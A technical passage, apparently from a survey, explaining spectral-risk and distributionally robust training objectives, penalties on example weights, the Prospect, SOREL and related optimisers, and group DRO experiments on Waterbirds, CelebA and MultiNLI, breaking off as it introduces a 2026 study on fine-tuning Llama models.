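The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm carries out the second step in a single pass through the list. Whenever a number is smaller than the one before it, the algorithm replaces both with their average. If that average is smaller than the number before it, the algorithm merges again, averaging over the whole block. Sorting takes on the order of n log n operations, and the pass takes on the order of n.

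For example, the extremile with r = 2 has the spectrum 0.04, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.36. With ν = 0.25, the aᵢ for the five losses are 0, −0.1, −0.1, 0.2 and 1.5. The first three are out of order, so the algorithm merges them into a block with the value −0.067 and leaves the last two unchanged. The resulting weights are 0.067, 0.107, 0.187, 0.28 and 0.36. The two highest losses keep the weights that the spectrum assigned them. The weights on the other three still total 0.36 but are more even.

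A KL penalty leads to a similar procedure. Each block again keeps the total weight that the spectrum gave it, split among its examples in proportion to exp(ℓᵢ/ν). In the table's capped weights, for example, the largest loss forms one block with weight 0.5, and the other four losses share the remaining 0.5.

### When a small penalty changes nothing

If the aᵢ are already in increasing order, the algorithm has nothing to merge. Then cᵢ = aᵢ, and the weights are exactly σᵢ, as if there were no penalty. This happens when

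2nν(σᵢ₊₁ − σᵢ) < ℓ₍ᵢ₊₁₎ − ℓ₍ᵢ₎

for every pair of neighbours, so that each gap between losses is large compared with the corresponding gap in the spectrum. For the extremile and the five losses, it holds for any ν below 0.125.

Mehta and colleagues use this to prove that a small enough positive ν can leave the trained model unchanged. They assume convex losses and add an ℓ2 penalty on the model's parameters, which makes the minimiser unique. They also assume that all n losses are different at the minimiser of the unpenalised risk. A small enough ν then leaves the weights at that point unchanged. The penalty on the weights can affect the objective's slope there only by changing the weights, so the slope remains zero and the same parameters minimise both objectives. Prospect, their algorithm for penalised spectral risks, can therefore also find the exact minimiser of an unpenalised one.

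The condition on the losses is restrictive because training against an adversary often produces ties, as it pushes the highest losses down until they meet others. For example, minimising the larger of (w − 1)² and (w + 1)² gives w = 0, where the two losses are equal. Even without ties, neighbouring losses lie close together in a large dataset, so the permitted ν may be tiny. The proof also covers only the chi-squared penalty. It could not extend to CVaR with a KL penalty, because KL weights are never exactly zero and CVaR requires zero weight outside the tail.

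### Smoother training

Without a penalty, a small change in the losses can change the weights completely. If CVaR covers the worse of two examples and their losses are 1.00 and 1.01, the second example has all the weight. If a training step swaps the losses, all the weight moves to the first. With a chi-squared penalty and ν = 1, the weights are 0.49875 and 0.50125, and the swap changes each by 0.0025.

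Mehta and colleagues prove a general version of this. When the losses change by some distance, the weights move by at most that distance divided by 2nν for the chi-squared penalty, or by ν for the KL penalty. As a result, if the individual losses have a well-defined slope everywhere, so does the objective, even where losses are tied. This makes the objective easier to minimise.

Mehta, Diakonikolas and Harchaoui (2024) point out in *DRAGO* that ν controls both how hard the objective is to minimise and how far the weights can shift in practice. One term in their bound on the number of training steps grows as 1/√ν, so it becomes about 32 times larger when ν falls from 1 to 0.001. They trained text classifiers with ν set to 1, 0.01 and 0.001, but compared only how quickly different algorithms approached the minimum, so the results do not show which setting was best for any group.

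### Single bad examples and small groups

A penalty should also keep one odd example from dominating training, and how well it does so depends heavily on the divergence. Suppose 999 of 1,000 examples have a loss of 0.1 and the other has a loss of 10, perhaps because its label is wrong. With a KL penalty and ν = 1, that example gets 95% of the total weight. A cap at α = 0.1 limits it to 1%, and a chi-squared penalty with ν = 1 gives it 0.6%. When the loss has no upper limit, as with cross-entropy, a moderate KL penalty alone is weak protection against bad labels.

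Keeping the weights near uniform also limits how much these penalties help small groups. Suppose that instead of one bad example, there is a minority of ten examples, each with a loss of 2, while the other 990 have a loss of 0.1. The minority makes up 1% of the data. With ν = 1, the KL penalty raises its share of the weight to 6.3% and the chi-squared penalty raises it only to 1.9%, whereas CVaR at α = 0.01 would give it all the weight.

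This weaker protection also appears in the guarantee. Let a group have a share π of the data. As in the bound for CVaR, the adversary could put equal weight on its members and none elsewhere. This now costs ν log(1/π) under the KL penalty and ν(1/π − 1) under the chi-squared penalty, so

average loss of the group ≤ penalised risk + ν log(1/π) for KL,

average loss of the group ≤ penalised risk + ν(1/π − 1) for chi-squared.

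If there is also a cap, π must be at least α. For a group of 1%, the extra terms are 4.6ν and 99ν. With ν = 1, the second bound is useless for most purposes, since a cross-entropy of 99 is far worse than the average for any reasonable model. The penalised risk gives a useful bound for a rare group only when ν is small relative to the losses, but a small ν makes training harder and lets single examples gain weight.

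### Penalties on the weights and penalties on the model

The full objective of Mehta and colleagues contains two penalties, which are easy to confuse:

minimise over w the maximum over q of Σ qᵢ ℓᵢ(w) − ν D(q‖uniform) + (μ/2)‖w‖².

The ν term restricts the adversary, and raising ν turns the method into ERM. Raising μ instead keeps the model's parameters small, so the model fits its training data less closely. ERM can include a μ term too.

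Only restrictions on the model, not penalties or caps on the weights, can stop a flexible model from fitting every training example. If all the losses are zero, the reweighted loss is zero for any choice of weights, so the adversary gains nothing by moving weight, however small the penalty. When Sagawa and colleagues recommend strong regularisation alongside group DRO, they mean restrictions on the model, such as ℓ2 penalties and early stopping.

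### Two studies from 2026

Wang and colleagues tested a KL penalty in a method for data from several known sources, which they call environments. A second neural network scores each example to set its weight within its environment, and the KL penalty, with coefficient β, pulls these weights towards uniform. The method also penalises a model if rescaling its output would change its loss in any environment, which is meant to favour features that work equally well in all of them.

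Their main comparison with and without the KL penalty uses synthetic data. One feature matches the label 80% of the time in all environments. In the hardest setting, a second, misleading feature matches the label 99.9% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but only 20% and 0.1% in the test environments. The test features are also noisier. The table gives means over three runs.

| Setting | Worst-group accuracy, no KL | Worst-group accuracy, KL | Effective sample size / n, no KL | Effective sample size / n, KL |
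|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 72.2% | 73.6% | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Medium | 68.4% | 70.5% | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Hard | 63.0% | 68.4% | 0.41 | 0.70 |

The penalty raised accuracy in every setting, with the largest gains where the weights had been most concentrated. But Wang and colleagues do not report how much the three runs varied, and this comparison did not include uniform weights. It is evidence that less concentrated weights worked better than more concentrated ones, but it does not show whether any reweighting was needed.

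In a further experiment on the hard setting, Wang and colleagues let the weighting network learn much faster, which made it reweight far more aggressively, and varied β, with five runs for each value. For β between 0.01 and 1, the effective sample size fell below 0.2% of n and worst-group accuracy was 53% to 54%. At β = 5, accuracy was 69%, but the effective sample size was 99.9% of n, so the weights were almost uniform. On the medium setting, with a slower weighting network, validation accuracy in the worst environment stayed between 72% and 73% for eight configurations with β ranging from 0 to 5. Slowing the weighting network can apparently have much of the same effect as a penalty.

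They also flipped 10% of the training labels in a task of recognising smiles in CelebA. CVaR weighting gave the mislabelled examples about twice their share of the weight, while the KL-penalised method gave them almost exactly their share. Accuracy in the worst environment was 46.2% with CVaR, 51.5% with the KL-penalised method and 50.3% with uniform weights. The last two differ by less than the spread between runs. The KL penalty may also have little to do with why the method did not upweight the wrong labels. The weighting network receives only the input, so it cannot easily give a mislabelled picture a different weight from similar ones, whereas CVaR ranks examples by losses that depend directly on the label.

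In *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ for Speech Representation Learning*, Khan, Cui and colleagues (2026) applied the same penalty to the pre-training of speech recognisers. The pre-training method uses a fixed random codebook to convert each short stretch of audio into one of 1,024 codes, and the model learns to predict the codes of hidden stretches. They used four codebooks at once and treated each as a group, so the adversary reweights four prediction tasks on the same recordings rather than speakers or languages.

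They pre-trained on about 8,100 hours of speech in five languages, then trained a separate recogniser for each language on labelled recordings. The table gives the word error rate, roughly the percentage of words transcribed wrongly. Portuguese had the least data and the highest error rate.

| Weights on the four codebooks | Average over five languages | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 8.9 | 18.9 |
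| Adversarial, no penalty | 9.1 | 20.0 |
| Adversarial, ν = 0.5 | 8.6 | 18.5 |
| Adversarial, ν = 1 | 8.4 | 17.7 |
| Adversarial, ν = 1.5 | 8.6 | 18.4 |

Unlike the synthetic comparison by Wang and colleagues, this one includes uniform weights. The penalised versions did better than uniform weights, and the unpenalised version did worse. At one training step, which Khan and colleagues picked arbitrarily, the unpenalised adversary had put all the weight on a codebook whose loss was only 0.04 above the next highest. In a run with a penalty, the four losses ranged from 3.41 to 3.58 and the weights from 0.234 to 0.278, which is what the exponential formula gives for ν = 1. The effective sample size was 3.98 out of 4. If those weights are typical, a very small departure from uniform weights cut the Portuguese error rate by more than a percentage point. Khan and colleagues report no repeated runs,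 so some of that gain may be due to chance.

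## Minimising a spectral risk, and what the experiments measured

In a spectral risk, an example's weight depends on the rank of its loss among all n losses, so every training step needs information about the whole dataset. Most training methods avoid processing the whole dataset at each step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), for example, updates the parameters using the gradient on a small random batch. This works for the average loss because the average over a random batch equals, in expectation, the average over the data. It fails for a spectral risk because the highest loss in a batch may be an ordinary loss in the full dataset.

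### What a batch gets wrong

The five losses used earlier (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 2.4) have a CVaR of 1.65 at α = 0.4. Suppose training applies the same CVaR within each random batch. In a batch of one, the only loss gets all the weight, so the expected value is the mean, 0.8, and the method is plain ERM. In a batch of two, the larger loss gets all the weight. It is 2.4 in four of the ten possible pairs, 0.9 in three, 0.4 in two and 0.2 in one, which gives an expected value of 1.33. Batches of three and four give about 1.54 and 1.58, and only the full set of five gives 1.65.

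More training steps do not remove this error. With batches of two, the five examples have expected weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, whereas the CVaR weights are 0, 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5. SGD therefore minimises a different spectral risk, with a flatter spectrum than the intended one.

In their 2022 paper, Mehta and colleagues bound the damage for convex losses with limited slopes and an ℓ2 penalty on the parameters. After T steps with batches of size m, the expected objective exceeds its minimum by at most

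2 C_s B (n − m)/n + a term that shrinks roughly as (log T)/T.

Here C_s is the largest distance between the spectrum s(t) and the uniform value of 1, and B is the largest gap between the highest and lowest loss for any model that training could reach. C_s is 9 for CVaR at α = 0.1 and 1 for the extremile with r = 2. The first term is zero only if the spectrum is uniform or the batch is the whole dataset.

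With batches of 64 from 20,000 examples, the factor (n − m)/n is 0.997, so the bound is hardly better than for a batch of one. The actual bias can be much smaller than the bound. For exponentially distributed losses with mean 1, for example, the true CVaR at α = 0.1 is 3.30 and its expected value on a batch of 64 is 3.23. This 2% error may not matter if a reasonable model is enough, but it prevents SGD from reaching the exact minimum.

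Larger batches reduce the bias but require more computation per step. The DRAGO paper by Mehta and colleagues, in its comparison of methods, reports that a 2020 analysis by Levy and colleagues requires a batch size on the order of B²/(αε²) to keep the error in the objective to ε, where B is now an upper limit on the losses. For losses between 0 and 1, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, that is about 100,000 examples, ignoring constant factors. On a smaller dataset, the method has to use all the data at every step.

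### Prospect, step by step

Prospect, the algorithm that Mehta and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids computing every loss at every step by remembering old ones. For each example it stores the most recently computed loss, the most recently computed gradient gᵢ, and the weight ρᵢ that the example had when Prospect stored that gradient. It also keeps the running sum ḡ = Σ ρᵢgᵢ. One pass over the data fills these tables, and each step then works as follows:

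1. Pick an example i at random and compute its gradient ∇ℓᵢ(w) at the current parameters.
2. Form the direction v = n qᵢ ∇ℓᵢ(w) − n ρᵢ gᵢ + ḡ, where qᵢ is the example's current weight.
3. Replace w by w − ηv, where η is the learning rate.
4. Compute one example's loss at the new parameters and update its entry in the table of losses.
5. Re-sort the table and recompute all n weights, using the isotonic regression described earlier.
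6. Replace gᵢ and ρᵢ by the example's new gradient and weight, and adjust ḡ to match.

All the gradients include μw, the gradient of the ℓ2 penalty. The proof uses a second random example in step 4, but Mehta and colleagues reuse example i in the experiments because it works about as well.

The first term of v corrects the bias. If i is equally likely to be any example, the average of n qᵢ ∇ℓᵢ(w) is Σ qᵢ ∇ℓᵢ(w), which is the gradient of the objective when the weights are correct. The weights are computed from a table of stored losses, most of which are slightly out of date. But as the parameters converge, the stored losses approach the current ones, and the penalty on the weights ensures that small errors in the losses cause only small errors in the weights.

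The other two terms reduce the noise from picking a single example. They form a control variate, a quantity with a known average that varies together with the one being estimated. For example, the two earlier losses, (w − 1)² and (w + 1)², have their reweighted minimum at w = 0, with weights of one half each. The true gradient there is zero, but the first term of v is −2 for one example and 2 for the other, so training on that term alone would keep moving w away from the minimum. Once Prospect has stored these gradients, subtracting n ρᵢ gᵢ and adding ḡ gives v = 0 whichever example it picks. This lets Prospect converge with a constant learning rate.

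### What a step costs

With d parameters, a Prospect step takes on the order of n + d operations, compared with nd for a gradient on the full dataset. Only one stored loss changes per step, so re-sorting moves a single entry. The gradient table generally stores nd numbers, but for linear models it stores only n, because each example's gradient is its input multiplied by one number.

The weight update can still take up most of the running time. In the Amazon experiment below, with 10,000 examples and 535 parameters, one step takes up to about 10,500 operations. A pass over the data has 10,000 steps, so it takes up to about 105 million operations, roughly 20 times as many as one full gradient. The headline claim that Prospect can converge two to three times faster than other methods is based on the number of passes over the data, so it doesn't account for this work. In the timing experiments,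 SGD ran about 100 times faster than Prospect but did not reach the minimum.

Mehta and colleagues prove that Prospect converges linearly for every ν > 0, provided that the losses are convex and smooth with limited slopes, μ is positive and the learning rate is small enough. Linear convergence means that each further digit of accuracy takes about the same number of steps. If ν is also large enough, reaching a squared distance of ε from the minimiser takes on the order of

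(n + κ · nσₙ) log(1/ε)

steps. Here nσₙ is the largest weight in the spectrum relative to a uniform weight, which is 1/α for CVaR, and κ = 1 + L/μ, where L limits how quickly the slope of a loss can change. The required ν grows with the size of the dataset, so the ν = 1 of the experiments almost certainly falls short of it. For smaller ν, the comparison in the DRAGO paper lists a much worse bound on Prospect's total cost, with a term proportional to 1/ν³. That is a weakness of the guarantee more than of the observed behaviour, since Prospect still compared well with the other methods at ν = 0.001.

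### Other ways to keep the weights current

LSVRG, from the 2022 paper by Mehta and colleagues, computes and sorts all n losses at the start of each round of training steps, then keeps the weights fixed for the whole round. It reduces noise with gradients from a saved copy of the model, so it needs no table of gradients. The weights become stale towards the end of a long round. In the 2022 experiments on the iWildCam photographs described below, Mehta and colleagues had to shorten the rounds from 20,000 steps to 100 to limit the resulting bias. LSVRG is guaranteed to converge only for large ν.

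SaddleSAGA, adapted from a general method that Palaniappan and Bach published in 2016, takes a small step in the weights each time instead of solving for the best ones. DRAGO also updates both the parameters and the weights gradually, but it works on batches. It draws some batches at random to estimate gradients and refreshes its stored values in a fixed cycle. With a batch of n/d examples, about 19 for the sizes above, computing the gradients takes about as much computation as updating the weights. DRAGO then updates the weights once per 19 examples, while Prospect updates them after every example. DRAGO also works with any closed convex uncertainty set, including ones that do not come from a spectrum.

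All these methods have guarantees for the penalised objective. *SOREL* (Ge and Jiang, 2025) proposes an algorithm for the spectral risk itself, with ν = 0. This case is difficult because the weights can switch back and forth between tied examples. For example, if the losses are (w − 1)² and (w + 1)², putting all the weight on the second and minimising gives w = −1. The first loss is then larger, and minimising it gives w = 1, so the procedure never reaches the solution at w = 0.

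SOREL prevents this by penalising the distance between the new weights and the previous ones:

q_new = the q in P(σ) that maximises Σ qᵢ ℓᵢ(w) − (1/2η) ‖q − q_old‖².

If η = 1/8 in the example and each round fully minimises the reweighted loss, the distance of each weight from one half halves every round, and w approaches 0. The penalty on changes in the weights vanishes once they stop moving, so it does not change the solution, unlike a penalty on distance from uniform weights. SOREL also limits how far the parameters move in each round.

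Ge and Jiang prove that the expected squared distance between SOREL's iterate and the solution falls as 1/K² after K rounds. This is slower than linear convergence, but the guarantee covers the unpenalised objective and doesn't assume that all losses differ at the solution. In practice, SOREL updates the weights once per pass over the data. On a dataset of power-plant output, Prospect needed fewer passes than SOREL but took much longer.

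The two groups of researchers report different behaviour without the penalty (ν = 0). In the appendices of the 2023 paper, LSVRG, SaddleSAGA and Prospect all seemed to converge linearly. Ge and Jiang, using the same five regression datasets, found that LSVRG and Prospect often stopped short of the true minimum, while SOREL reached it.

### From the sample to the population

An exact minimum on the training sample is useful only if it resembles a minimum for the population. The results described earlier concern the value of the risk, but training algorithms follow its slope. Subgradients extend gradients to points where a function has a kink, which a spectral risk has where two losses are tied. Le (2026), in *Convergence of empirical subgradients for optimal transport-based objectives*, proves that, with enough data, every subgradient of the sample's spectral risk is close to a subgradient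 of the population's risk at some nearby set of parameters. Every critical point of the sample's risk, where training can stop, is likewise close to a critical point of the population's risk.

The loss need not be convex or bounded, but its gradient must vary continuously with the parameters. This excludes networks with kinked units, such as rectified linear units. The spectrum must be non-decreasing, bounded and continuous except on a negligible set, conditions that CVaR meets. In related problems with kinks, Le constructs examples where samples consistently produce a local minimum that the population does not have. These examples are not spectral risks, so they do not prove that CVaR training fails for networks with kinked units.

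The theorem gives no rate, so it cannot be used to work out how many examples are enough. It also guarantees only that training ends near a critical point of the population risk, and that point may be a poor one when the losses are not convex.

### Comparisons between optimisers

Mehta and colleagues tested Prospect only on linear models with fixed features, for which the losses are convex. In the main experiments, they set ν = 1 and μ = 1/n. With their chi-squared penalty, ν = 1 keeps the weights moderate. An example whose loss is 1 above the average gets about 1.5 times its normal share of the weight, before the limits of the spectrum apply.

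The experiments measured progress as the fraction of the initial gap to the minimum that remained. On five regression datasets with between 244 and 7,654 training examples, SGD failed to converge at any learning rate, and Adam, a widely used variant, often stalled with about 1% of the gap left. For CVaR on concrete-strength data, Prospect reduced the gap to 10⁻⁸ of its initial size in less than half the passes that LSVRG needed. These results support the theory about minibatch bias, but they concern only the training objective.

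Two further experiments measured fairness by statistical parity, which requires a model's predictions to have the same distribution in every group. One used hospital records of diabetes patients to predict readmission, with men and women as the groups. Under CVaR, the parity gap over the last ten passes averaged 0.82% with Prospect and 1.38% with LSVRG. The gap was stable with Prospect but fluctuated by 0.25 percentage points with LSVRG. These fluctuations don't include the uncertainty from testing on only 1,000 patients, where a difference of about half a percentage point may correspond to only a few predictions.

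The other fairness experiment predicted income from census data, with race as the group attribute. On the CVaR objective, SGD still had about a tenth of the initial gap to the minimum left, yet it scored better on parity than the methods that came closer. So a lower spectral risk did not ensure a fairer model by this measure. One possible reason is that parity depends on a model's predictions rather than its losses. A model that predicts the same income for everyone satisfies parity perfectly, however large its losses, and a poorly trained model may be closer to doing this.

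Mehta and colleagues also used two datasets with a shift between training and test data. In Amazon Reviews, the model predicts a rating from one to five stars, and the test reviews come from people who wrote none of the training reviews. The features came from BERT, a pre-trained language model that the researchers had fine-tuned on separate reviews. They defined the groups by true rating, so worst-group error here is the error on the rating the model most often gets wrong, not on a group of reviewers.

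Under the extremile, this error was 77.38% with Prospect and 77.53% with SaddleSAGA. The difference of 0.15 percentage points is about a tenth of the fluctuation in SaddleSAGA's result over the last ten passes. With either optimiser, the model misclassified more than three quarters of the reviews in its worst group.

The task in the iWildCam dataset is to identify the animal in a photograph taken by an automatic camera in the wild. The dataset has 60 classes, and Mehta and colleagues reported the median error across them instead of the worst. Prospect and LSVRG had a median error almost one percentage point lower than SaddleSAGA's, but the median can improve while the worst class stays the same.

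In each of these comparisons, every optimiser minimised the same spectral risk. The results can help someone choose an algorithm for minimising that risk, but they cannot show that minimising it is better than minimising the average loss. The appendices vary the spectrum, ν, μ and the optimiser, but include no ERM baseline.

### Comparisons with ERM

Mehta and colleagues (2022) trained linear classifiers on 20,000 iWildCam photographs and compared the quantiles of the test loss. The median loss was similar for ERM and the spectral risks, but above the median, ERM could have much higher losses. CVaR lowered the losses beyond the 95th percentile but generally did worse than ERM on the rest. The extremile and the exponential spectral risk were generally better than ERM across the whole distribution.

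This is evidence that minimising a spectral risk can lower the tail of the test loss, though a lower cross-entropy need not mean fewer mistakes. The extremile and the exponential risk did better than ERM across the whole distribution, so some of their advantage may come from less overfitting, as Duchi and Namkoong suspected in their dog-breed experiment.

Ge and Jiang compared ERM with spectral risks on the task of predicting from census data whether an adult has a job. Among employed adults, they measured how often the model was correct in each of two racial groups. The gap between the groups was 2.09 percentage points with ERM. The table gives the gap for each spectral risk and optimiser, all without a penalty on the weights.

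| Spectral risk | SGD | LSVRG | Prospect | SOREL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Exponential | 2.47 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.77 |
| Extremile | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

CVaR and the extremile reduced the gap by more than half with every optimiser, so the choice of risk mattered more than the choice of algorithm. With the exponential risk, SGD widened the gap compared with ERM, while the other three optimisers narrowed it. But a gap can shrink because the model gets worse for the better-served group, so we can't conclude from these figures that the worse-off group gained.

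In a second task, predicting law students' grades, Ge and Jiang measured how far the average prediction for each racial group was from the overall average. The sum of these distances fell from 0.052 with ERM to about 0.039 with CVaR. The three specialised optimisers gave almost identical sums, although SOREL came much closer to the minimum of the training objective.

Their Amazon experiment has no ERM baseline either. SOREL had the lowest worst-group error, but all four optimisers had errors of roughly 80% to 81% under CVaR and 75% to 77% under the extremile. Changing the spectrum again had a larger effect than changing the optimiser.

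Ge and Jiang also trained employment models on data from California and tested them in Connecticut, Hawaii, West Virginia and Florida. The CVaR models often had both higher accuracy and a smaller gap between racial groups than the ERM model. This experiment is more relevant to distribution shift than the comparisons between optimisers, but it covers only one task and one training state. It also measures overall accuracy rather than accuracy in the worst-off group.

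## The case for weighting known groups and regularising strongly

Weighting training examples by their losses alone may put the extra weight on a neglected group or on hard cases scattered across all groups. Sagawa and colleagues remove this uncertainty by labelling the group of every training example and minimising the worst group's average loss. They combine this with regularisation strong enough to stop the model from fitting its training data perfectly. In their experiments, the combination worked far better than either part alone.

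### Why name the groups

Let L_g(w) be the average loss on group g. Group DRO minimises

max over g of L_g(w).

The adversary maximises Σ q_g L_g(w) over the group weights q_g by putting all the weight on the group with the highest loss. Training needs a group label for each example, but the model does not take the label as an input, so the label is not needed at test time.

Sagawa and colleagues use predefined groups because an adversary that can reweight single examples can produce many distributions that no real test set would resemble. Group DRO allows fewer reweightings, but they can be more extreme. On Waterbirds, its adversary can raise the share of waterbirds on land from 1.2% of the data to 100%, but it must weight the 56 pictures in that group equally. CVaR would need a tail fraction of 1.2% to allow the same shift, and its adversary could then put all the weight on any 56 pictures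 in the training set.

### The worst group as a spectral risk

Group DRO is a spectral risk applied to the losses of groups instead of examples. Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, describe the family of such risks, which includes the CVaR over groups that Williamson and Menon used.

| Risk over groups | Weights, smallest loss first | Value |
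|---|---|---|
| Average over groups | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.70 |
| CVaR over groups, α = 0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.15 |
| Group DRO | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1.50 |

The average over groups differs from ERM unless all groups are the same size, because ERM weights each group by its number of examples.

Soma and colleagues recommend CVaR over groups when a few groups may be outliers, for example because an algorithm generated the grouping. Group DRO could then put all its weight on a group that no model can fit. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2023) proposes averaging the k highest group losses for the same reason. The guarantee is weaker, because CVaR does not bound the loss of every group. In the example, CVaR is 1.15 although one group has a loss of 1.5.

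### How the group weights change during training

Finding the worst group exactly would require a pass over all the data before every training step. Sagawa and colleagues instead adjust the group weights a little at a time. All weights start out equal, and each step works as follows:

1. Pick a group g at random, with equal probability for every group, and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η_q ℓ), where ℓ is the loss on the example and η_q is a step size.
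3. Divide all the weights by their sum.
4. Move the parameters against q_g ∇ℓ, using a separate learning rate.

In a batched version, the update multiplies each group's weight by exp(η_q L_g), where L_g is the group's average loss in the batch. Suppose two groups have weights of 0.5 each and losses of 0.2 and 1.2, and the step size η_q is 0.5. The first update multiplies the weights by e^0.1 and e^0.6, which gives 0.553 and 0.911. Dividing by their sum gives 0.378 and 0.622. If the model then improves on the second group and the losses become 0.3 and 0.9, the next update multiplies the weights by e^0.15 and e^0.45, and dividing by the new sum gives 0.310 and 0.690.

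The second group gained weight even though its loss fell, because that loss was still the higher of the two. Each weight is proportional to the exponential of η_q times the sum of the group's past losses, whereas the weights under a KL penalty depend only on current losses. If one group's loss stays even slightly higher than the other's, that group therefore eventually gets nearly all the weight. With a step size η_q of 0.01 and a constant difference in loss of 0.1, the ratio of the weights grows by a factor of e every 1,000 steps.

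To prevent this concentration, *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026), which applies group DRO to medical scans, adds a KL penalty that pulls the group weights towards uniform. Its algorithm treats the loss of any group missing from a batch as zero, which lowers that group's weight. This could matter for rare groups, since a random batch of 32 examples contains no member of a 1% group about 72% of the time. Sagawa and colleagues avoid the problem in their algorithm by drawing every group equally often.

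For convex losses, they prove that the error in the objective falls as 1/√T after T steps. Their bound on the steps needed for a given accuracy grows roughly with the square of the number of groups. Soma and colleagues reduce this to roughly linear growth by drawing groups according to their current weights and dividing the observed loss by q_g in the weight update. This improvement matters more for hundreds of groups than for the four or six in the standard test beds. Soma and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on their best rate by more than a constant factor. Neither guarantee covers neural networks.

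### The experiment

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned pre-trained networks with ERM and with group DRO, using a ResNet-50 for the image datasets (Waterbirds and CelebA) and BERT for MultiNLI. Under standard settings, they trained until the networks fitted the data, which took 300 passes on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI. For strong regularisation, they raised the coefficient of the ℓ2 penalty from 0.0001 to 1 on Waterbirds and to 0.1 on CelebA. For early stopping, they stopped after one pass over Waterbirds (38 steps with batches of 128), one over CelebA or three over MultiNLI.

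The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Setting | Test bed | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Standard | CelebA | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 99.9% | 65.7% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | CelebA | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
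| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6% | 66.0% | 83.3% | 77.7% |

Under standard settings, group DRO had the same worst-group accuracy as ERM on CelebA and almost the same on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, group DRO's was 17 points higher, although both models classified every training picture correctly. Sagawa and colleagues don't mention this exception when they describe the two methods as performing similarly.

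Regularisation alone lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, it fell from 60.0% to 21.3% with the strong penalty and to 6.7% with early stopping. Only combining regularisation with group DRO produced large gains, and the right form of regularisation depended on the model. For BERT, none of the seven penalties tested between 0.01 and 10 improved worst-group accuracy.

With early stopping, group DRO's average test accuracy was only 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points below ERM's.

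### Why the combination works

A group's test loss is its training loss plus a gap:

test loss of group g = L_g(w) + δ_g.

The group weights depend only on the training loss. When that loss is close to zero for every group, almost all of the test loss comes from the gap between training and test loss, which does not affect the weights. On CelebA, unregularised group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 100% in training and 41.1% in testing, a difference of 59 points. The strong penalty reduced the difference to 7 points for group DRO and 3 points for ERM.

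A strongly regularised model has to get some training examples wrong, and the weights determine which ones. Blond men make up less than 1% of CelebA, so ERM can misclassify them with little effect on its average loss. ERM classified only 40.4% of its worst training group correctly, compared with 93.4% for group DRO. This difference carried over to the test data because regularisation had made the gaps between training and test accuracy small. The explanation is also consistent with Duchi and Namkoong's result that, with unlimited data, weighting the tail matters only when a model cannot fit everyone equally well.

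### An allowance for small groups

Even with regularisation, small groups tend to have larger gaps. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, training and test accuracy differed by 15.4 percentage points for the smallest group and by 1.0 for the largest. Equal training losses would therefore leave the smallest group worse off on new data. Sagawa and colleagues add an allowance for the expected gap and minimise

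max over g of ( L_g(w) + C/√n_g ),

where n_g is the number of training examples in group g and C is a constant to tune. They took the square root from theoretical bounds on how the gap between training and test loss shrinks with more data.

C = 2 worked best for Waterbirds on the validation data. The allowance is then 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. If training makes the adjusted losses equal, the smaller group's training loss is 0.23 lower than the larger group's. C = 4 was too large, and small groups did better at the expense of large ones.

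The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where even the smallest group has 1,387 examples, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. The adjustment would not affect ERM, because it would only add a constant to the average loss. It also cannot replace regularisation, because moving weight to the smallest group has little effect once the model fits all the training data.

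### Comparison with fixed group weights

Giving every group the same fixed total weight is simpler than group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues compared the two, implementing the fixed weights by sampling every group equally often. For each method, they tuned the ℓ2 penalty and stopping time for worst-group accuracy on validation data. They also tuned the constant C for group DRO, which gave it an additional advantage. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, with the standard error from the limited number of test examples in brackets.

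| Test bed | ERM | Equal group weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (1.9) | 88.0% (1.3) | 91.4% (1.1) |
| CelebA | 47.8% (3.7) | 83.3% (2.8) | 88.9% (2.3) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% (1.6) | 64.8% (1.6) | 77.7% (1.4) |

On the two image datasets, equal group weights achieved more than 85% of group DRO's improvement over ERM. The remaining difference on CelebA is ten of the 180 pictures of blond men in the test set. These two results are only weak evidence that the weights need to depend on the losses.

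MultiNLI is a much better case for group DRO, which leads by 13 percentage points there. Equal weights did slightly worse than ERM, which Sagawa and colleagues attribute to too much emphasis on the rare group at the expense of the others. The rare group's 1,521 examples got a sixth of the total weight, about 23 times their natural share, whether or not they were harder to learn. Group DRO, by contrast, raises a group's weight only while its loss is high.

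### Group DRO in language models

Larger models do not always benefit from the standard algorithm. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama language models to label sentences in messages between patients and clinicians. The labels include nine communication codes, such as giving information or sharing a decision, which served as the groups. The training data contained only 1,268 sentences.

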